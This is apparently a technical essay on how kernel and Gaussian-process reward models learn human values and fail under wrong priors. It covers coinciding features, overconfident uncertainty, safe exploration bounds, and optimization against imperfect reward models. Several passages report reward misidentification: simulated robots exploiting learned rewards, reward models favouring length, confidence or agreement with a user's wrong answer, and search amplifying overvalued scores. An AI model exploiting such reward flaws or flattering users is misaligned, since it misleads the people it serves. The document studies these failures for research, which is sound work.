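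For a reward model, this suggests starting with typical cases if judgments are very scarce and broadening the range as more become available. But the method requires knowing the exact mix of test cases, and developers rarely know in advance which situations a system will meet.

### Too little weight, the wrong patterns, or no weight

A prior can have the wrong eigenvalues or the wrong eigenfunctions, or it can give a pattern no weight. The table compares the bias for a value of variance 1 in training conditions, again with κ = 1. The right prior puts the whole value in one pattern of weight 0.5.

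| Prior | Error with 100 judgments | Error with 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Right pattern, weight 0.5 | 0.0004 | below 0.0000001 |
| Right pattern, weight 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.0004 |
| Value and weight spread evenly over 100 patterns | 0.44 | 0.0004 |
| Right pattern, weight zero | 1 | 1 |

A wrong eigenvalue slows learning. If the kernel gives a pattern a hundredth of the weight, the learner needs a hundred times as many judgments to reach the same error. Too much weight on irrelevant patterns also slows learning, because their prior variance adds to κ. If a kernel has extra patterns with a total weight of 1, spread so thinly that the learner recovers none of them, κ rises from 1 to about 2, and the share the learner recovers of the pattern with η = 0.001 falls from 9% to 5%.

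Wrong eigenfunctions can make a simple value complicated. "Taking something without consent is bad" might be a single pattern in people's similarities but a mixture of a hundred patterns in a kernel that groups actions by the objects involved. In the table, each of those patterns gets a hundredth of the weight, so the bias is the same as for an eigenvalue a hundred times too small. The variance is larger, because the learner has to estimate a hundred coefficients instead of one from noisy judgments. With 100 judgments and a noise variance of 1, the variance adds about 0.18 to the error when the value is spread over 100 patterns, and less than 0.002 when it lies in one.

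Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of mismatch directly in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, where a teacher uses one set of features and a student uses another. For a linear target, the teacher affects the student's error only through the target's total variance and its projection onto each of the student's patterns. The student's features therefore need not resemble the teacher's. A value carries over well if its projection falls mainly on patterns the student weights heavily.

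Giving a pattern zero weight is the only one of these mistakes that more judgments never correct. The learned function can't contain the missing pattern, so the whole pattern remains as error, multiplied by its prominence in the new mix of situations. The missing pattern also acts as noise in the estimates of every other pattern. Canatar and colleagues found that this can make error rise temporarily as judgments accumulate, even when people's scores are perfectly consistent.

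With a small dataset, zero weight and a very small weight leave similar errors. For the pattern with coefficient 0.3, the error after 100 judgments is 0.074 if η is 0.001 and 0.09 if η is zero. After 10,000 judgments with κ at 1, the error falls to 0.0007 with the small weight but stays at 0.09 with zero weight. If the pattern then becomes ten times more prominent, these errors rise to 0.007 and 0.9.

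Representational alignment doesn't reveal the difference either. Deleting the second pattern from the kernel with weights of 0.5 and 0.001 barely changes any similarity, and the correlation between the old and new similarities stays above 0.9999. Two agents can agree almost perfectly about which cases are alike even though one of them can't learn something that matters to the other.

A pattern can have zero weight because of the training cases, even if the kernel's formula gives it some. If the judged cases never vary in some respect, patterns that depend only on that variation get no weight. Neither does the contrast between two features that always occur together. Canatar and colleagues show that a narrow range of training cases can have almost the same effect. They used a kernel with a limited number of waves on a line. When the training cases covered the whole range, the learner needed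 about as many cases as waves to match the target. When they covered only part of it, some eigenvalues fell almost to zero, and matching the target beyond the training range took at least a hundred times as many cases.

Leaving out weak features can still reduce error when judgments are scarce. Canatar and colleagues studied a target with most of its variance in 40 directions and a little in 20 more. With fewer than 60 judged cases, training on only the 40 main directions gave a lower error than training on all 60 directions. With more cases, leaving out the 20 weaker directions caused a permanent error that training on all 60 avoided.

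### What the formulas assume

Canatar and colleagues derived the error formula with the replica method from statistical physics. They needed the average of a logarithm over all possible training sets, which is hard to compute directly. Instead, they considered n copies of the learner that share a training set, solved the problem for whole numbers n, and extended the answer to n = 0. This extension is not guaranteed to be valid. They also treated the copies as interchangeable and approximated certain sums of patterns as Gaussian, and the derivation formally requires a very large number of judged cases.

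Two analyses support the results for a test on the training mix. Bordelon and colleagues reached the same learning curves by a different approximation, which follows how the estimate changes as cases arrive one at a time. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, then proved the error formula for finite numbers of cases, with explicit bounds on how far off it can be. Their proof requires that the heavily weighted patterns rarely take extreme values and that the remaining patterns together act like a constant amount of added noise.

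The guarantee on the formula's accuracy can be loose. For one standard family of kernels on cases with d features, the formula's relative error is at most of order d^(−1/4), which is 0.45 for 24 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The formula was far more accurate than that in simulations with 24 features. But Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that one can easily construct kernels whose test error never settles near a predictable value, so the formula can't hold for every kernel.

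They also prove that generalized cross-validation, which estimates the test error from the judged cases alone, is accurate under the same conditions over a range of values of σ², including zero. Developers can therefore use it to choose a nearly optimal σ² without knowing the true smoothness. This works only for the training mix. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) points out that the error on training cases is a biased estimate of the error on a different mix.

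Loureiro and colleagues rigorously prove many earlier replica results, but only for Gaussian features. They conjecture that a wide class of real data behaves the same way, and show examples where it doesn't. For shifted mixes, *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) uses random matrix theory to derive exact large-sample formulas. These apply to regression on random features, which approximates kernel regression when there are many features. Misiakiewicz and Saeed's theorem doesn't cover shifted mixes, so we still rely more on experiments to support the error formula for new situations than the one for the training mix.

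## What the kernel treats as the same, and features that coincide in training

If a kernel treats two cases as the same, the learner can't learn the difference between them from more judgments. The opposite mistake, separating cases that people regard as equivalent, only slows learning. When two features always coincide in training, the learner can follow the wrong one even if the kernel represents both, because the judgments never show which one people care about.

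### Merging cases that people distinguish

A reward model whose kernel ignores consent gives the same score to borrowing a neighbour's bicycle with and without asking, unless the two actions have different prior means. If they do, the scores differ by exactly the difference in prior means, whatever people say about either action.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, express this limit through the penalty ‖f‖². They study invariant kernels, whose values stay the same when either case is transformed, for example by shifting an image sideways. Under an invariant kernel, any function that distinguishes a case from its transformed version has an infinite norm, so kernel ridge regression cannot select it.

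When the kernel treats two cases as the same but people judge them differently, the learner averages the judgments. Suppose people score borrowing after asking +1 and borrowing without asking −1, and 90% of the judged borrowings follow a request. With enough judgments, the prediction for both actions settles at 0.8, and the mean squared error on this mix is 0.36. If half of the borrowings happen without asking once the model is in use, the error rises to 1.64.

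A kernel merges two actions only if it gives them a similarity of exactly 1. Below that, the learner can still recover some of the difference between their scores. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 judgments on each action, it recovers 83% of the difference at a similarity of 0.95, 9% at 0.999, and none at 1. Wynn and colleagues' length kernel merged many actions because it compared them only by the length of their descriptions.

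### Splitting cases that people treat alike

Suppose a kernel gives two wordings of the same theft, "take a coin from a shop" and "pocket a coin in a store", a similarity of only 0.3. After one exact judgment of −2 on the first wording, a learner with a prior mean of zero predicts −0.6 for the second. A judgment on the second wording would correct the error, so the low similarity increases the data the learner needs but doesn't rule out the right answer.

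Developers can build in the equivalence by averaging the kernel over both wordings. Every similarity within the pair becomes (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, and the prediction from the single judgment is now −2 for both. Keeping the original kernel and copying the judgment to the second wording has the same effect. Mei and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent for any discrete group of transformations. (A group contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each.) Averaging the finished predictions is weaker. It would give −1.3 for both wordings here, and it brings no significant gain in the high-dimensional problems that Mei and colleagues analyse.

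Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove how much data a built-in invariance saves. If the true function really has the invariance and the regularization is well chosen, the expected squared error is at most of order

(σ²V/n)^(m/(m + d/2))

Here m is the smoothness of the true function, n is the number of judgments and σ² is the noise variance. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of cases, with equivalent cases treated as a single point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate.

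A finite group divides V by the number of transformations, so if every action has ten equivalent versions, one judgment is as informative as ten would be with an ordinary kernel. A continuous group can also lower the dimension d. Suppose cases have six features that each vary around a circle, two of them don't matter, and m is 4. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many judgments with an ordinary kernel, but 1,000 times as many with a kernel that ignores the two irrelevant features. The ordinary kernel's error still falls to zero.

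The number of equivalent versions can overstate the saving. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, a 2021 paper on finite groups, shows that the gain approaches the size of the group only as the sample grows. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, where d is the number of features, learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes on the order of d^ℓ judgments with an ordinary kernel and d^(ℓ−1) with a kernel that ignores cyclic shifts. For a quadratic rule with 30 features, that means roughly 30 judgments instead of 900. The saving can remain a factor of d even when the group contains infinitely many shifts.

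### When quality and length always agree

Suppose each answer has a quality q and a length s, where +1 means good or long and −1 means bad or short. People care only about quality, so an answer's true score is q. In training, though, every good answer is long and every bad answer is short. The learner has a prior mean of zero and the kernel

k = a²qq′ + b²ss′,

where a and b are the weights on quality and length. It can learn any function of the form uq + vs, and since q equals s in every judged case, it fits the judgments exactly whenever u + v = 1. The penalty, u²/a² + v²/b², decides among these fits. It is smallest for

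prediction = (a²q + b²s) / (a² + b²).

For a new answer that is bad but long (q = −1, s = +1), the prediction is (9 − 1)/10 = +0.8 if b = 3a and −0.8 if a = 3b. Both learners score every training case perfectly, and would also do so on held-out cases from the same mix.

More data of the same kind can't separate the two features, because each new judgment has q = s and so repeats the condition u + v = 1. If the judgments are noisy, repetition makes the estimate of u + v more precise, but it provides no information about u − v, which determines the score of a long, bad answer. The kernel fixes u − v, however many judgments there are.

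Judgments on answers where quality and length disagree do provide this information. The table assumes that the learner has already learned u + v and that a² + b² = 1. It also assumes that the further judgments have a noise variance of 1 and average −1, the true score of a long, bad answer.

| Judgments on long, bad answers | Prediction if b = 3a | Prediction if a = 3b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
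| 1 | 0.32 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.90 |
| 25 | −0.82 | −0.98 |

Three such judgments are enough to reverse the sign for the learner that favours length. If quality and length disagree in 1% of ordinary cases, it would take about 2,500 randomly sampled cases to collect 25 of these judgments.

Comparisons can also separate features that coincide in training. If people call a long and a short answer of the same quality equally good, the learner obtains the condition 2v = 0, which removes length from the score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies such ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A tie has no effect if the model already rates the two answers equally, so the method selects the ties for which the model's implicit rewards differ most. These reduced reliance on irrelevant features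 about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding people's reasons for their preferences to the comparisons also significantly reduces confusion between coinciding features.

Moya and colleagues describe earlier theory in which a learner can keep relying on style despite unlimited data, even when style and quality don't coincide perfectly. This can happen because style differs on average between preferred and rejected answers, or because differences in style correlate with differences in quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that cancelling the average difference leaves the effect of the correlation in place. But for correlation to cause lasting reliance, there must also be some further mismatch, such as a learner that can't represent how quality determines people's choices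 and uses style to compensate. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the learner could represent the quality scores behind them, unlimited comparisons would drive the weight on style to zero, as long as style and quality didn't coincide perfectly.

### High test accuracy and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in neural-network reward models for simulated robots. For each of three tasks, they generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a robot to maximise the model's scores. They then compared this robot with one trained on the true reward.

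| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the reward models scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones. The failures therefore came from the rewards, not from poor training of the robots.

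In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front during training. In front of the mouth, signed and absolute distance give the same ranking, but behind the head they give opposite rankings. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved its performance.

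These features didn't coincide perfectly with the true reward, and removing them raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence against them. But across the experiments, accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor predictor of how well the robots performed. Tien and colleagues observed models with over 99% test accuracy that still produced poor behaviour.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a related failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of fetching it. The agents received the true reward, so a coincidence in training can mislead a system even when its reward is correct.

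### Length and style in reward models for chatbots

Reward models for chatbots also respond to features that merely accompany good answers. In *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues regressed a reward model's scores on features of the text, before and after training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, but eloquence still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40.

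*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separates length from correctness by using three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

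| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, performed at chance unless the correct answer was also the longer one. It resembles the learner with b = 3a. Developers curated the other four models' training data to remove a preference for length, and those models give correct answers lower scores when they are long. A model that ignored length would have the same figure in both columns, so the curation seems to have replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias against them.

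An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" also lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise get right, the models preferred a response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

### PRISM

Once developers know which features are irrelevant, they can try to make the reward model ignore them. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) introduce PRISM, a method for doing this with several features at once. They call features such as length, tone and flattery "shortcuts", and treat changes to them as a group of transformations. Averaging a kernel over all transformations of both answers, as with the two wordings of the theft, yields a kernel that these changes don't affect. Finding the exact average takes too much computation,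 so they approximate it with the random features from *Learning with Group Invariant Features* (Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio, 2015).

In practice, PRISM changes the training objective in two ways. First, the preferred answer has to win by a slightly larger margin when the two answers in a comparison have similar shortcuts, some of which PRISM measures by counting and others by asking GPT-4o for a score. This puts more weight on comparisons that the shortcuts can't explain, though by at most about 11% with the settings Ye and colleagues chose. Second, PRISM penalises any correlation between rewards and shortcuts within each batch of training data.

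The theory and the method don't match closely. The kernel in the theory doesn't depend on length, but the kernel in the training objective does, because it compares the two answers' lengths. The reward still comes from a language model that can represent length.

Ye and colleagues also give a bound on PRISM's expected loss. The proof compares the learned reward with the best reward of limited size under the kernel, and the gap shrinks as the numbers of comparisons, sampled transformations and random features grow. If people care about something the kernel ignores, the best available reward is itself poor, and increasing these numbers does not improve it. The bound also applies only to comparisons drawn from the training mix, where relying on a coinciding feature does no harm, so it gives no guarantee for long, bad answers.

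PRISM scored modestly better than earlier methods. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning, it scored 87.8, against 87.0 for the next-best method and 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from content, it averaged 71.0, against 70.1 for the next-best method. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, so gaps of less than a point are weak evidence that PRISM is better.

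RM-Bench's hard comparisons come closest to the quality and length example. In these comparisons, the better answer always has a lower level of style than the worse one (*BiasReducer*, 2026). PRISM got 46.9% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, while another model in the same table got 53.0%. PRISM did best on the easy comparisons, where it scored 90.6%.

Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, unlike those of an ordinary reward model. But a low correlation across a whole benchmark can hide a bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a different method for removing length bias. It cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the recent reward models they tested then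 favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias had been in either direction.

### Invariances that people don't hold

PRISM works only with shortcuts that developers have identified in advance, and developers can misidentify them. Ye and colleagues, for example, extract creativity and helpfulness as shortcuts. Penalising a correlation between reward and helpfulness makes the model less likely to reward what people asked for.

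Length raises the same difficulty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists it among the factors that should not affect a reward. But a 500-word reply to a request for a one-sentence summary is worse because of its length, as is a one-sentence reply to a request for a detailed plan. A kernel that ignores length must give the same score to replies that differ only in length, even when one suits the request and the other doesn't, so this attempt to remove a bias creates an error that further judgments can't repair.

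An experiment by Fein and colleagues shows the harm such a merger can do. They added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. They then removed the directions in the model's internal activations that represented stated confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39, which suggests that those directions had mostly carried a blanket preference for confident statements. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 because that model's directions also carried useful information. Removing only half of each direction's contribution left that model's correlation at 0.35.

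Even when a feature is irrelevant, removing it from the kernel can shift the reward onto another feature. Suppose the quality and length example also includes stated confidence, t, which coincides with quality in training too. The squared weights are 1 for quality, 4 for length and 5 for confidence. A bad, short, confident answer then scores (−1 − 4 + 5)/10 = 0. If developers remove length from the kernel, the same answer scores (−1 + 5)/6 = 0.67, because confidence takes over most of the weight that length had.

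Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar shift when they trained a chatbot with a penalty on length. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty counts length against an answer instead of ignoring it, so the experiment doesn't exactly match the calculation.

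Flattery is harder to separate from agreement that people want. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. People want a reward model to distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one, and a kernel that puts no weight on agreement can't represent that distinction unless some other feature does.

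## Whether a learner with the wrong prior can tell that it is wrong

A learner with a wrong prior is often as confident as one with the right prior. Its error bars come from its kernel, so they are narrow wherever the kernel wrongly treats a new case as similar to past ones. Researchers have proved wider bounds that cover the truth, but using them requires knowledge about human values, or about the kernel's errors, that the judgments don't provide. The problem gets worse when a system searches for high scores, because the search favours cases that the learner overrates.

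### Error bars computed without the scores

In the coin example, the right learner and the one with swapped similarities both give a standard deviation of 0.60 for taking a coin from a shop. The swapped learner predicts +1.75, but the human similarities imply −1.75, which is almost six of those standard deviations away. With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance depends only on which cases people judged, not on how they judged them, so the standard deviation would still be 0.60 if people had praised stealing candy and condemned returning a wallet.

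Sollich notes that a student can estimate its own average error only by assuming that its prior is correct. The actual average depends on both kernels. Beckers and colleagues give a formula that, for a single score, amounts to

expected squared error = k(x, x) − 2wᵀk∗ + wᵀKw

Here k, k∗ and K contain the true similarities, while w contains the kriging weights the learner computes from its own similarities. If the learner's kernel is right, the result equals its posterior variance. The swapped learner gives the candy a weight of −0.06 and the wallet 0.81, so its expected squared error is 1.58, but the posterior variance it computes is 0.36. Predicting the prior mean would give an expected squared error of 1, so on average this learner would do better if it ignored both judgments. These figures average over all the scores people might have given. For the scores they did give, the squared gap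 between the two learners' predictions is 12.25.

A learner that fits its kernel to the data does use the scores. Scores of −2 and +2 are large for a prior with variance 1, and a variance of 5 fits them best. Refitting raises the standard deviation for the coin to 1.33, so the two predictions are 2.6 standard deviations apart. But the two learners have the same K and the same scores, so they make the same adjustment, and the swapped learner still predicts +1.75.

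### Fitted kernels that become overconfident

Fitting the prior can also make error bars too narrow. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) studied a prior that closely approximates the squared-exponential kernel and chose its length scale by maximum likelihood. They asked how often a region holding, say, 95% of the posterior probability contains the true function.

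As data accumulate, the chance that the learner's uncertainty region contains the true function falls to zero for a large class of functions of finite smoothness, those whose waves shrink as a fixed power of their frequency. This happens even if the user widens the region by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). Maximum likelihood picks too long a length scale, and the prior then gives high-frequency waves so little variance that the learner reports almost no uncertainty about them. Functions whose waves shrink exponentially suit this prior better, and widening the region by a constant factor is enough to cover them.

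The theorem concerns an idealised model of regression, but Hadji and Szabó found the same problem in ordinary regression with the squared-exponential kernel. They repeated an experiment 100 times and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at three points, including the function's peak. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

| Method | x = 0.25 | Peak (x = 0.319) | x = 0.75 | Average width |
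|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted length scale | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Same, intervals widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Length scale shortened after fitting | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

At x = 0.25, coverage with the fitted length scale was 84% with 100 cases and fell with more data, so the overconfidence got worse. Hadji and Szabó recommend shortening the length scale, because widening the intervals by log n makes them needlessly wide. But in their figures, the intervals with the shortened length scale still missed the peak half the time.

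A better fitting method cannot solve this in general. Hadji and Szabó cite earlier proofs that, when the true smoothness is unknown, no procedure can guarantee coverage for all functions and also make its regions as small as each function's smoothness allows. Achieving both requires an assumption that rules out the problematic functions in advance.

### Bounds that allow for a wrong kernel

Another approach is to assume that the size ‖f‖ of the true function under the kernel is at most some number B. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) prove error bounds under this assumption in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. If the assumption holds and the scores are exact, the prediction is never wrong by more than B standard deviations. Noisy scores add a term that developers can calculate from the data, the noise level and the failure rate they will accept.

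Whether the learner's band contains the right score then depends on B. In the coin example, the smallest function that fits the two judgments has size 3.2 under either kernel. With B = 3.2, the swapped learner's band for the coin runs from −0.1 to 3.6, which excludes the human score of −1.75. Under the swapped kernel, a function that also gives the coin its human score must have a size of at least 6.7. With B = 6.7, the band runs from −2.2 to 5.7 and contains that score. But developers can learn from the two judgments only that B must be at least 3.2. To learn that it must be at least 6.7, they would need to know the coin's human score.

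If a squared-exponential kernel's length scale is r times too short and cases have d features, ‖f‖ can increase by a factor of up to r^(d/2). For r = 2.5, the maximum factor is 1.6 with one feature but about 930,000 with thirty. Fiedler and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the bound stays valid without any change when the length scale is too short. Their simulations used one feature and r = 2.5, and the band never failed.

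A length scale 2.5 times too long did cause failures. Fiedler and colleagues tested 50 random functions with 10,000 datasets each. When they allowed a failure rate of 10%, the band exceeded that rate for 2 functions. When they allowed 0.01%, it exceeded that rate for 13. This smoother kernel also gave a slightly smaller multiplier for the standard deviation, 4.16 instead of 4.45 at an allowed rate of 1%. They found no excess failures when they generated the test functions by a more common method, so a simulated check can miss the problem.

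They also prove a bound for any wrong kernel whose similarities are all within a known distance of the true ones. The bound held in every run, but the band it gave was about 95 wide on average, while the function they plot as an example can only take values from −2 to 2. This band does depend on the scores, but only on their overall size, so exchanging praise and blame would leave it unchanged.

The bound from Beckers and colleagues replaces each term of the expected squared error with its worst value over the user's list of candidate kernels. If the list contains the right and the swapped kernels from the coin example, the bound is 1.76 for both learners. The actual expected squared error is 1.58 for the swapped learner and 0.36 for the right one. Developers can use such a bound to tell that one of the candidates would be badly wrong, but not which one.

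### Guarantees for safe exploration

Engineers who tune robots and other machines rely on these bounds to avoid damage. In safe Bayesian optimization, an algorithm tries one setting at a time and must never try one whose score falls below a threshold. The best-known method, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe. It uses a GP to calculate a lower bound on the score of other settings, and uses this bound to determine which it may try next.

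Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reported that every implementation they knew of replaced the proven bound with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function of size 10, using the correct kernel. With the two-standard-deviation rule, 2,862 runs tried something unsafe. With the proven bound and the correct B, the assumed limit on the function's size, none did. With B set to 2.5, 1,338 did, although the method is meant to keep such runs to at most 1%. Setting B very high doesn't solve the problem, because the lower bounds become so low that the algorithm stops exploring.

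In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say they know of no way to derive B from what engineers typically know about a machine. They conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't at present be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on B. Their alternative, LoSBO, doesn't use the GP to check safety. It assumes that scores change by at most L per unit of distance and that noise never exceeds E. After observing a score y, it treats a setting at distance d as safe only if y − E − Ld is above the threshold. The kernel still guides the search, but a wrong kernel can no longer cause a violation.

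For moral judgments, this shifts the difficulty to choosing a distance measure. Suppose distance is one minus the similarity of the wording. Borrowing a bicycle after asking and borrowing it without asking are then 0.05 apart but have scores of +1 and −1, so L must be at least 40. With a threshold of zero and no noise, the approved action's score guarantees only that actions within 0.025 of it meet the threshold, which excludes nearly all other actions. A distance that reflected consent would allow a much smaller L, but developers who had one could also have built a better kernel.

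More recent work questions whether L is easier to know than B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating either is similarly hard. It offers an algorithm that deliberately overestimates B from data, and proves that the algorithm is safe. Fiedler and colleagues had already objected to estimating L during a run, because the trials that supply the data must also be safe. The same objection applies to B. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms still use a fixed multiplier, so their guarantees mean little in practice. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at every step, given its assumptions and a starting set of safe settings. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), cites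 safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters and says it isn't always clear how to set them when the objective is truly unknown.

### What a search for high scores adds

A chatbot trained on a reward model, or a system that uses one to pick the best of many drafts, tends to produce new answers that the model scores highly. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that such optimization can systematically favour answers the model overvalues, which amplifies its errors instead of averaging over them.

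Suppose a learner scores 1,000 equally good answers, and its scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. On average, the top score is 1.9 too high. With 100 answers it is 1.5 too high, and with ten it is 0.9 too high. If the answers' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer ranks first partly because it is better, and with 1,000 answers its score is on average only 1.0 too high.

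A learner with the right prior avoids this overstatement. Its prediction is the average true value given the judgments, so choosing the highest prediction doesn't make that prediction too high on average. In the last example, the winner's raw score averages 3.8, and the right prior shrinks it to 2.8, which is the winner's average true value. A learner that assumes a prior variance that is far too large hardly shrinks the score.

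Search is most damaging when a few cases have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose the learner uses badly wrong similarities for 10 of the 1,000 equally good answers, and its errors on those ten have a standard deviation of 3. The typical error over all 1,000 rises only from 0.60 to 0.67, which a test on random answers would barely detect, but the top-scored answer is one of those ten about 95% of the time.

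### A loss that feedback doesn't remove

These calculations involve a single choice. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, analyse a learner that keeps choosing actions and sees a noisy score for each one it takes. Its regret is the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. They define ε as the largest gap, over all actions, between the true function and the closest function whose size under the learner's kernel is at most B. After T rounds, the regret of their algorithms is at most of order

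B√(γT) + γ√T + εT√γ

The quantity γ is the most information that T observations could give about the function under the prior. For common kernels it grows slowly with T. When it grows slowly enough, the first two terms divided by T shrink towards zero, as in ordinary learning. The third term leaves an average loss of up to about ε√γ per round, however long the learner continues. Bogunovic and Krause show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order ε per round. The factor √γ can be large. For a linear kernel with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 17, ignoring constants.

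A wrong prior can contribute to ε or to B, depending on the error. If the kernel ignores consent, the model must give borrowing the same score with and without asking. People score the two +1 and −1, so ε is at least 1 and the loss may be permanent. If B is at least 6.7, the swapped kernel from the coin example can represent the human scores for all three actions, so ε is zero for those actions and the wrong similarities only slow learning.

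Ordinary error bars fail here because a learner's standard deviation for an action shrinks like 1/√t as it repeats the action, but an error of ε in its assumptions doesn't shrink. Bogunovic and Krause's first algorithm therefore adds ε√t/σ to the multiplier of the standard deviation, where σ² is the assumed noise variance. This keeps the band at least about ε wide, but the algorithm needs ε as an input.

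Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm doesn't require ε as an input. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the last, and always tries the action with the largest posterior variance. After each episode it discards actions that look inferior. Because its error bars may be wrong, it can discard the best action, but they prove that a nearly optimal one survives. The regret bound is the same up to logarithmic factors. So a learner can limit the harm from a wrong prior even when the size of the error is unknown, provided that it receives true scores for the actions it takes and may try the ones it is most uncertain about. A fixed reward model receives no such scores, and a safety rule forbids trying uncertain actions.

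### Penalties, refusals and new kinds of held-out case

Developers who can't let a system experiment might penalise uncertain scores or refuse cases unlike those already judged. The table applies both remedies to five invented examples of prior errors. People's true score is −1.75 in the coin example and −1 in the others. The purchase example assumes an exponential kernel, a score of +2 for a $10 purchase, and a true length scale of a tenfold change in price.

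| Prior error and new case | Prediction | Reported standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations | Highest similarity to a judged case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped similarities: taking a coin | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Length scale ten times too long: a $1,000 purchase | 1.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Consent ignored: borrowing without asking | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too much weight on length, which matched quality in training: a long, bad answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
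| Prior mean two points too high: an action unlike any judged | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

The penalty makes the score negative in the last two rows. It works for the long, bad answer because the kernel represents both quality and length, and the posterior variance reflects that no judgment has separated them. It does nothing when the kernel ignores consent, because the learner then gives both kinds of borrowing the same score, with no uncertainty about the difference. For the coin, a penalty of three standard deviations would be enough. But the swapped learner would give "return a lost purse" the same prediction and standard deviation if it had the same similarities to the two judged actions, so no penalty based on those two numbers could reject the theft without also rejecting the good deed.

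Developers often measure a large reward model's uncertainty by the disagreement among the models in an ensemble. Formenti and colleagues found this measure only moderately informative, because the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement contained about a sixth of the errors.

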